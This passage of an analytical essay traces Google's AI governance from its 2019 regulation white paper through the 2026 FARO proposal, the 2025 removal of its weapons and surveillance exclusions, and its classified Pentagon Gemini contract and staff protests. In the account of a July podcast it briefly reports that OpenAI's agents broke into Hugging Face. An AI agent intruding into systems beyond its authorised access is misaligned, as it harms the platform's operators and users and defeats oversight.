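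Google had already ruled out weapons in its AI Principles and declined to sell general facial recognition. Both decisions are consistent with the paper's position that companies may refuse legal work while governments decide what everyone may do. The delay is harder to defend, because a government can make a democratic decision and still want technical advice from a company that understands the technology. Leaving the matter to governments was also not neutral in practice, since without new law most of these uses stay legal for any company willing to offer them.

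Google later published only fragments of the views it had promised. The external advisory council, which was to discuss facial recognition, never met. In its June 2019 update on the principles, Google repeated its support for "smart regulation" by sector and referred readers back to the white paper. In *Building a responsible regulatory framework for AI* (2020), it stated more strongly that AI is "too important not to regulate". That paper includes little on contentious uses beyond the remark that facial recognition is far riskier in public surveillance than for unlocking a phone, and it has no position on weapons.

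### How light were the requests?

Reporters mostly read the 2019 paper as a call for regulatory restraint. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, wrote that Google had urged governments to avoid excessive regulation. Biometric Update described a "limited approach to legislation" that was more abstract than Microsoft's recent proposals on facial recognition but much broader.

Chou defended the caution in an interview with Wired, which Biometric Update quoted. She said governments had been asking what practical steps they could take, and that it was not yet "super obvious what things should be regulated and what shouldn't". Sandra Wachter, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Wired that the paper was "a good initial list" but left a gap in "how to govern those things".

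The requests largely support the reporters' reading. Google summarised them as twelve suggested actions, half of which are requests for examples, guidance or assessments. A few could lead to binding rules, such as minimum standards for explanations, a list of decisions that AI may not make alone, and extra liability rules for high-risk uses. But Google also asks governments to consider protecting companies through safe harbours and liability caps, and it does not ask for a new regulator, a licence or a penalty. The clearest exception to this light approach is the limit on AI in criminal judgments, which Google would keep even if that meant more bias.

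Wachter's criticism is the more useful one, because even a strict standard does little if nobody has to enforce it. Google left most enforcement to existing regulators without asking whether they had the staff or expertise for it.

### The 2026 proposal

Seven years later, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) did propose a new regulator, a frontier AI regulatory organisation (FARO) for the most capable models. Walker (2026) introduced the paper on 25 June 2026 in a signed post, *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, in which he rejected "a false choice between over-regulation and no regulation". The paper itself again names no authors.

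The main model for FARO is FINRA, a private body that regulates American brokers under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Industry would fund FARO, and its board would combine independent directors with industry representatives. A federal department such as Commerce, Treasury or Energy would oversee FARO.

Any company that had developed a frontier model would become a member. At first, a frontier model could mean one whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. A capability test would soon replace that threshold, measuring how much a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

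Each company would publish its own safety framework, and before releasing a substantially new model it would attest to FARO that it had followed the framework. Independent auditors would check this once a year. At this stage a company with a weak framework could pass by following it. Once FARO had agreed technical standards, auditors could test the models directly.

Google left important powers unclear. It wrote that FARO should "enforce" scientific measures of safety, but named no penalty and did not say that FARO could block a release. Walker called the audits "voluntary" in his post, while the paper says companies could eventually be "required" to submit to them. Companies would have a chance to fix any problems before the audit reports went to FARO in confidence.

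For frontier models, this is still a real change. In 2019 Google thought existing bodies would almost always be enough, and it wanted most developers to certify their own systems. It now accepts a new institution, outside auditors and a check before release. It also asks for some firm rules on widely used AI, including protections for children who use chatbots and compulsory watermarks in AI-generated media. The watermarks belatedly address part of the question it raised in 2019 about trust in what people see.

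Google's underlying approach has changed less. For most AI, it still wants governments to apply and adjust existing law. FARO is a form of co-regulation, which Google already favoured in 2019. Google also still wants the industry's expertise to be central in setting the rules.

Gregory Gondwe, who studies journalism and AI at the University of Alabama, criticised both halves of the plan in *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* (2026). He argued that Google was deciding which harms deserved a new institution. Existing law works best when there is a specific act, an identifiable victim and a responsible party, but a local newspaper may lose readers gradually as chatbots summarise its reporting, without any one summary clearly breaking the law. He also doubted that FARO would be independent, since the companies it regulated would fund it, supply much of its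 knowledge and sit on its board. He wanted a board with a public-interest majority, funding required by law, public summaries of audits, and limits on staff moving between FARO and the companies.

Walker defended the plan in a July podcast interview, Frazier and Walker's *Scaling Laws* (2026). He called it "light-touch" regulation and said that private funding would let FARO pay computer scientists market salaries. He argued that laws can stay fixed for years while models advance every few months. The host, Kevin Frazier, asked whether something stronger was needed after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Walker replied that FARO would complement, not replace, testing by government agencies. When Frazier raised the fear that large companies would use FARO to keep out competitors, Walker said its designers should learn from similar bodies about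 boards and incentives, then returned to the need for expertise.

He is right that a regulator needs people who understand the models, and that government salaries make them hard to hire. But this concerns how to fund FARO and whom to employ. A compulsory levy could pay the same salaries without giving the companies board seats, so Gondwe's main objection still stands.

Federal oversight was the plan's best protection against control by the industry, and by September it was in doubt. OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies intended to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by early 2027.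 According to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), they had wanted federal supervision, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. The new body would reportedly set standards for testing and incident reports and certify auditors, but its enforcement powers were still undefined. Without government oversight, it would be self-regulation by the industry, and Walker's July defence, which relied on that oversight, would no longer apply.

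## What did the principles mean for military work after Project Maven?

### Servers for the next contractor

Google's share of Project Maven ended in March 2019, but the programme continued under another contractor. The Intercept reported on 1 March that Walker had emailed staff about the handover. He wrote that the new company, which he did not name, would run some of the work on Google's servers using a "basic compute service, rather than Cloud AI or other Cloud Services", and that Google's internal review had approved the company. He did not explain which parts of Maven would run this way or what Google would earn.

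Walker was distinguishing between renting out computers and supplying the AI that runs on them. Customers who buy basic computing get processors, memory and storage and install their own software, while Cloud AI customers get Google's trained models or its tools for training new ones. Under the arrangement in the email, another company's software would find the trucks in drone footage, and Google would provide only the computers it ran on.

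The 2018 wording mostly supports him. Google had promised not to "design or deploy AI" for the excluded uses, and a rented server is not AI. Basic computing is also general-purpose, and the contractor could have rented it from Amazon or Microsoft. Both facts counted in a project's favour under the seventh objective. But under that objective reviewers also had to consider a technology's likely use, which Google knew exactly in this case. Greene had also written that Google needed principles to clarify "how our cloud and our AI could be used", which suggests that she meant them to cover both.

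Google had itself taken the broader view in October 2018, when it withdrew from the competition for the Pentagon's JEDI cloud contract. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026), Alex Turner, a research scientist who later resigned over military work, credits the principles with that withdrawal, though Google also lacked some of the certifications it needed. If the principles could count against a cloud contract in October, it is odd that "basic compute" settled the matter the following March.

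### The reset

Walker argued publicly for defence work in November 2019, at a conference of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created. He shared the stage with Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who had overseen Maven. According to Breaking Defense's *Google To Pentagon*, Walker said that Google had pressed "the reset button" until it could develop its own principles, standards and reviews. He called this a decision about "a discrete contract, not a broader statement" about working with the Pentagon, and said it had been frustrating to hear people doubt Google's commitment to national security.

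He then listed Google's existing defense work. The company was working with the Pentagon's Joint AI Center on cybersecurity, healthcare and business automation, and with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on detecting deepfakes, making AI systems less brittle and improving computer hardware. Walker said Google was "eager to do more," and Defense One's *Google Wants More Work from the Defense Department* adds that the company was seeking certifications to provide cloud services for classified data.

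The reset explains a pause better than it explains Google's exit. Google had its principles and review groups by December 2018, three months before the Maven contract ended, so it could have reviewed a renewal. Instead it let the contract lapse, and Walker stopped short of saying that Google would return to the project. The protest is the obvious further reason. Shanahan spoke about it more openly than Walker, saying that some of Google's engineers on Maven had felt "a little bit ostracized" by colleagues. He insisted that Maven was not a weapons project and blamed the trouble partly on Google's reluctance to discuss the project.

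Roll Call's *Google looks past Project Maven to work anew with the Pentagon* reported that Walker traced Google's choice of non-weapons work to the AI Principles. But he explained the choice by citing inexperience. He said that AI in weapons was "a nascent technology" and that Google was not pursuing it "given our background". Those reasons could stop applying as the technology matured and Google gained experience, whereas the published exclusion of weapons work included no such reasons and had no end date.

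Over the next few years Google won much of the work it had wanted. In December 2022 it shared a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract with Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. It also sold cloud services to Israel under a contract called Project Nimbus. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, writes that Nimbus supplies Israel's military with advanced AI tools. Walker's distinction between computing and AI could not justify supplying those tools, so Google would have had to rely on the exclusions' narrower terms, such as "principal purpose".

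### The rewriting of February 2025

On 4 February 2025 Google replaced the seven objectives and four exclusions with three broad principles: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, signed the announcement. Google's *AI Principles* contains the full new text.

| Subject | 2018 | 2025 |
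|---|---|---|
| Benefits and risks | Go ahead if benefits substantially exceed risks, but exclude technologies that cause "overall harm" | Go ahead if benefits substantially outweigh risks |
| Weapons | Excluded, if injury is the "principal purpose or implementation" | No mention |
| Surveillance | Excluded, if it violates internationally accepted norms | No mention |
| International law and human rights | Excluded, if the purpose contravenes widely accepted principles | Oversight and due diligence should "align with" those principles |

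Google's principles have weighed benefits against risks from the start, but the 2018 version was supposed to rule out some uses before any weighing. International law also has a weaker role. It used to be a ground for refusing a project, but is now one of several things that human oversight should align with, alongside "user goals" and social responsibility. Google doesn't say which takes priority when they conflict.

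In the announcement, Google's first reason was that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology with billions of users, while the G7, the International Organization for Standardization and individual democracies had published their own frameworks. Google also gave a geopolitical reason. It said that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should win, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that "supports national security".

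The growth of AI is a good reason to rewrite a document from 2018 but a poor one for dropping the weapons exclusion, because a technology with more uses also has more that a company might want to refuse. The geopolitical argument is directly relevant to weapons, though Hassabis and Manyika never applied it to them. Fortune (2025) carried an AFP report that the announcement did not mention the old promises. Bicheno (2025), in *If you don’t like Google’s AI principles… well, it has others*, pointed out that the section on excluded applications had still been online the week before.

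The new text drew immediate criticism from outside Google. The privacy group EPIC called the change a broken promise in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025). A letter to Pichai dated 19 February, published by Senator Markey's office (2025), criticized the new text for raising "more questions than answers" about what Google would and would not develop.

Employees questioned the executives at a staff meeting that month. HR Grapevine (2025) quotes Walker as answering that "a lot has changed since 2018." He said it was good for society that Google had a role in "those conversations", and suggested that strict prohibitions might not suit more nuanced geopolitical needs. His answer was franker than the announcement because he conceded that the old text had contained prohibitions and that Google had found them too strict.

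### Gemini on classified networks

In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a Gemini-based platform for its staff. In March 2026 Google supplied AI agents for the Pentagon's three million personnel to use on unclassified systems only. The Pentagon next turned to classified networks, where it wanted suppliers to accept "all lawful uses" of their models.

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, refused to sign without guarantees against mass domestic surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons. The government moved to cancel Anthropic's contracts, and the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk". OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI accepted the Pentagon's wording.

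Google followed on Monday 27 April 2026. Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reported that the deal amended an existing contract and gave the Pentagon API access, which lets the department's own software send requests to Google's models. The Pentagon may use them for "any lawful government purpose". Press reports describe three terms that bear on limits:

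- The AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, including the selection of targets, without "appropriate human oversight and control".
- Google has no right to control or veto the government's lawful operational decisions.
- Google must help to adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

The first term looks like the guarantee Anthropic wanted, but lawyers doubt that it binds anyone. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee that the Pentagon would not use its models for certain kinds of domestic surveillance, and that Google's contract lacked such a guarantee. He cautioned that OpenAI had published only part of its contract and that the rest might undermine the guarantee. In his reading, Google has to remove any safeguard in the model that blocks something lawful the government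 wants. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, called Google's terms "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's on the available evidence.

The wording has other gaps. In a contract, "should" normally expresses advice, while "shall" creates a duty. The phrase about human oversight comes after both uses of AI, so it could be read as allowing mass surveillance if someone supervises it. "Lawful" is also a weak limit on surveillance in the United States, because agencies can buy people's data from commercial brokers and analyse it with AI, as legal experts told Nolan. The clause also covers only domestic surveillance, so it doesn't protect people abroad.

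Google would struggle to detect a breach in any case. The Pentagon isolates its classified networks from the public internet, so, as The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal* explains, Google cannot see what users ask, what answers they get or what they do with them. In 2018, by contrast, Google knew that Maven's software was labelling drone footage.

### The letter and Walker's memo

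On the day Google signed the contract, employees sent Pichai a letter asking him to refuse it. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reported more than 600 signatures, including those of over 20 directors and vice presidents. The signatories argued that Google could not monitor classified work, so it could rule out harmful uses only by rejecting all such work. That would also have excluded harmless work, such as defending classified computers from hackers. Turner thought the limit should be set elsewhere, but he signed because he preferred this limit to none.

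Walker answered in a memo to staff on 28 April, quoted in the Financial Times' *Google told staff it is ‘proud’ of Pentagon AI contract*. He wrote that Google had "proudly worked with defence departments since Google's earliest days" and would continue to. He said that it had done classified work before, on cybersecurity, translation for diplomats and veterans' healthcare, and that governments could already run open-source AI on their own systems for national security. He agreed that AI was not appropriate for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, and said Google would support military uses "in line with the approaches of other major AI labs".

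His precedents are weaker than they look, because a reviewer can assess known purposes such as translation and healthcare in advance, whereas the new contract covers every lawful purpose. His point about open-source AI is stronger, since the Pentagon would still have had AI if Google had refused. But it would not have had Gemini, which it evidently wanted enough to negotiate for. His remark about other labs departs most from 2018, when Google set its own limits regardless of what its competitors did. By April 2026, the leading lab with stricter terms was fighting the government in court.

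The protest did not persuade Google this time. The letter had about a thousand signatures by early May, a quarter of the number in 2018. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many colleagues had not heard of the contract, and that an internal memo on military partnerships, very probably Walker's, did not explicitly acknowledge it. A former employee who had resigned over Maven said that Google had since shut down many of the internal mailing lists that staff once used to organise.

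Some people left instead, but Google kept the contract. René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on Android security, announced his departure in June and said he hoped Google's leaders would rediscover their moral compass (Stenlund, 2026, *Google-chef lämnar i protest*). Turner published his essay in July. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who had worked on using AI to route electricity more efficiently, resigned in October over Google's contracts with the American and Israeli militaries. That month the BBC spoke to several DeepMind staff who had resigned or were leaving over military AI, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026).

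### Did Google break its word?

In an interview that Turner quotes, Hassabis said, "Nothing's changed about our principles." He argued that the fundamental test had always been whether benefits substantially outweighed the risk of harm, and that Google still respected international law and human rights. He said that the world had instead become more dangerous, and that nobody could now take it for granted that democratic values would win.

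A lot supports him. Google promised further military work in the 2018 announcement, and Walker repeated this in 2019, so employees who thought Google had left defence were mistaken. The 2018 text was also more lenient towards general-purpose tools than custom ones, and Gemini through an API is general-purpose. There is also a democratic argument, since elected governments answer to courts and voters for how they fight. Google itself wrote in its 2019 white paper that leaving the most contentious decisions about AI to companies would be undemocratic.

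Google still seems to refuse some purpose-built weapons technology, even without a published rule against it. The best evidence is that in February 2026, a year after removing the exclusions from its principles, it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build technology for directing swarms of autonomous drones by voice. Google had already advanced in the contest. Its official reason was a lack of "resourcing", but The Next Web, citing records that Bloomberg had seen, reports that the decision followed an internal ethics review.

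Turner answers that a principle is a commitment people make in advance so that they cannot argue themselves out of it later. A promise to weigh benefits against harms does not qualify, because it leaves every decision open. Google named things it would not do and then deleted the list, so in his view it cannot say that nothing has changed. He adds that even the weighing fails on a classified network, because Google cannot assess uses it never learns about.

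Turner also denies that Google had to choose between serving democracies and keeping limits. In March 2026 he drafted a 25-page framework that would have let Google sell to the military under two conditions. People would have to control each use of force, with a neutral auditor to check, and the customer could not use AI to turn bulk data into profiles of people it was not already investigating. Google could still have worked on missile defence and logistics. Hassabis told Turner to have two senior policy staff evaluate the framework, but Turner says they never did. He accepts that the Pentagon would have refused such terms, but says Google could then have declined to sell. He admits that his account of the private discussions is one-sided, because he does not quote what others told him in confidence.

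The 2018 weapons exclusion might have allowed the 2026 contract, because injuring people is not Gemini's principal purpose. The surveillance exclusion would have been harder to meet, because its standard was internationally accepted norms, while the contract's is what the law allows. If American law permits some surveillance of foreigners that those norms forbid, the contract lets the Pentagon use Gemini for it, although Google promised in 2018 not to deploy AI for such surveillance. Under the 2018 text, Google would have needed at least a binding clause against such uses. Hassabis is therefore right about defence work in general but wrong about the exclusions.

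The timing does not settle the dispute over Google's motives. Rivalry with China was already an argument against Google's caution in 2019, when the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff criticised the company's work in China, and Google kept the exclusions. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was a real change, but Google waited three more years and then acted within weeks of Donald Trump's inauguration. That timing favours Turner's side. On the other hand, Google dropped the exclusions a year before the Pentagon threatened Anthropic, so it was not reacting to that threat. Military demand for AI had been growing throughout, so Google gave up more potential business each year it kept the exclusions. But international tension was driving much of that demand, which makes it hard to separate Google's stated reason from the commercial one.
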